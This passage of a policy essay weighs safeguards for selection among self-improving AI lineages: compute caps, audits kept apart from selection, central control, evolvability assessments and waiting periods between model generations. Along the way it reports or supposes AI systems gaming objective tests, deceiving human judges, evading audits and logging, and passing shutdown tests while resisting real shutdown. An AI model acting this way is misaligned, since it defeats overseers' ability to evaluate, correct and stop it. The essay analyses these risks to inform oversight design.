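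The cap also limits the damage from hitchhiking. If the most capable lineage happens to have a hidden fault, half the chips in the example will still run other lineages. The experiments with archives and islands support keeping alternatives, but they measured performance, so they support a safety benefit only indirectly. The drawback is that those other lineages are weaker.

Capping each lineage's share of compute has weaknesses too. A lineage could split in name only and collect two shares, so the laboratory would have to take common ancestry into account. Lineages built on the same base model may also have the same fault, in which case the cap would preserve that fault in several lineages. A cap also doesn't make a model safe if it can do serious harm with only a few chips.

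Slower rounds give people more time to test each generation. If a model fails on one task in 10,000, a laboratory that runs 1,000 tests a day has about a 75% chance of seeing a failure within 14 days and a 99.8% chance within 60. This assumes that the tests resemble real tasks and that the model behaves the same way in both.

Less frequent rounds also delay the effects of selection. In the earlier example, the careful lineage's share fell to about 4% after five years of monthly rounds. With quarterly rounds, it would still be 26% after the same period. The share keeps falling either way, so the extra time helps only if the laboratory uses it to improve the tests or change what earns compute.

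### Objective tests or human judges?

Harris provisionally recommends basing reproduction on performance at a well-defined computational task, with an upper limit on fitness. Using such a task would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. A confident explanation of a bad result can impress a human judge, but it wouldn't improve a score based on how fast the model's code runs.

However, models can exploit flaws in objective tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 did. The researchers caught this by reading the agent's code, which took human judgement.

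Much of alignment also has no objective score. Software can record whether an agent stopped when told to or opened a forbidden file, but it is much harder to write a program that judges whether a research plan is frank about its weaknesses or whether advice serves the person who asked for it. If compute depended only on performance on computational tasks, selection would do nothing to preserve these qualities, and successive redesigns could erode them.

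Allocating compute by human judgment creates pressure to deceive the judges, and allocating it by objective tasks leaves much of alignment unprotected. Combining the two in one score doesn't remove the pressure to deceive, because the judges' opinions still affect which models get compute.

Some human checks might work better if they don't decide which lineages get compute. Suppose 40% of lineages are honest, 50% are deceptive in ways an audit can detect, and 10% are deceptive in ways it can't. If the laboratory drops every lineage that fails the audit and divides the compute among the rest, the share of undetectably deceptive lineages doubles to 20%. The laboratory could instead treat the failures as evidence that its selection test is faulty, repair the test and restart all the lineages from earlier copies. The audit would then help people find faults while putting much less pressure on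 models to evade it. Baker and colleagues found that penalising what a monitor saw made the monitor less useful, which supports keeping such checks separate from selection.

This approach is more disruptive, because a failed audit can set back every lineage, including the honest ones. A laboratory under commercial pressure would be tempted to drop only the lineages that failed and carry on.

### Central control of AI reproduction

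An allocation rule inside one laboratory can't stop rivals from rewarding capability alone. Müller and colleagues' main recommendation is centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they think this control must be "absolute and complete", because imperfect control selects for systems that evade it.

That standard makes the proposal hard to carry out. Nobody can recall every copy of a model whose weights are already public, so central control would require restricting the release of future weights, the chips that run them, or both. Controlling reproduction also doesn't determine what the controller selects for, and a central authority's mistakes would affect every lineage at once.

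Besides nuclear power, Boudry cites the AstraZeneca vaccine as a case of harmful precaution. Some countries suspended it because of rare blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots. By delaying useful systems, strict control of AI could similarly do more harm than it prevents. The two sides agree on a narrower measure, the ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

*Instrumental succession*, an August 2026 article, recommends almost the opposite of central control. It predicts that recursive self-improvement will happen in any case and recommends that policy enable it with "humans in the loop". Researchers would work with AI scientists and engineers to decide when people can leave particular oversight roles while keeping oversight of the whole system. The article warns against unnecessary technical barriers to AI capabilities and argues that governance must address the behaviour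 of companies and states, since they shape AI systems in the early stages.

Under Lo and Zhao's condition, this plan would depend on evaluations being accurate enough that alignment pays. Accuracy may fall below that level if people leave the roles in which they evaluate individual systems. AI evaluators could keep it high, but the laboratory would then have to know that these evaluators are accurate and don't favour lineages related to their own.

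### Measuring whether a system can evolve

The evolvability risk assessment that Rana and Singh proposed in a letter of July 2026 would check a deployment for five properties:

- It can copy itself or create new instances without people.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist from one version to the next.
- It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
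- Rewards, benchmarks, market success or evasion determine which versions survive.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as a web browser, cloud computing or robots.

To illustrate why this is urgent, they describe Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and subordinate agents during a single run. The system can also update the underlying model without restarting.

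The letter proposes basing release decisions on specific conditions. Agents couldn't acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that developers could revoke. Agents would run in isolated environments, with independent logs of their high-risk actions. Developers would also specify shutdown tests in advance, to check whether an agent still accepts correction in situations unlike those it was trained for.

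These conditions would suit a competition for compute well, because most of them are easier to verify than a model's motives. The five properties are less useful as a threshold. A competition between self-improving lineages would have at least three of them by design, and many ordinary assistants with memory, tools and subordinate agents might qualify too. The letter gives no numerical limit on copying or inheritance.

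Breeders can measure how strongly a trait is inherited. If the agents that a laboratory selects as parents score ten points above the population's average on some trait, and their successors average four points above it, about 40% of the parents' advantage carried over. A regulator could make the same measurement for a tendency to evade logging, and treat a high figure as a warning that selection could quickly spread that tendency. The result would still depend on the test, since an agent that recognised a shutdown test could pass it and resist a real shutdown.

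### A wait before a new model builds the next

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei suggests laws to slow the whole process and prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

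Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the delay as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could get longer over time.

Critics mostly object that the waits are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days.

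Forecasters have tried to estimate the effect more carefully. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37.

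The delays are short because a company can keep doing research with the best model it has already cleared, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Both sets of estimates rely on modelling by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent. The group's figures also have wide uncertainty.

Dwarkesh Patel supports the wait but would have it begin only when the company releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the argument that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it shouldn't trust the model to build the next one. Public use would also expose the model to far more situations than internal tests can. The drawback is that a release gives people who may misuse the model access to it while it still has undiscovered faults.

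The wait also favors lineages that improve in small steps, because it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If the law defined a significant gain as 10%, a lineage that improved by 9% a month would never have to wait, and after six months it would be 68% better. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. A regulator could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that had completed a wait.

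Lifland would prefer a limit on the compute that companies may use for AI research, along with a longer wait. That would make compute scarcer for every lineage, but it wouldn't change which lineages win. He believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.
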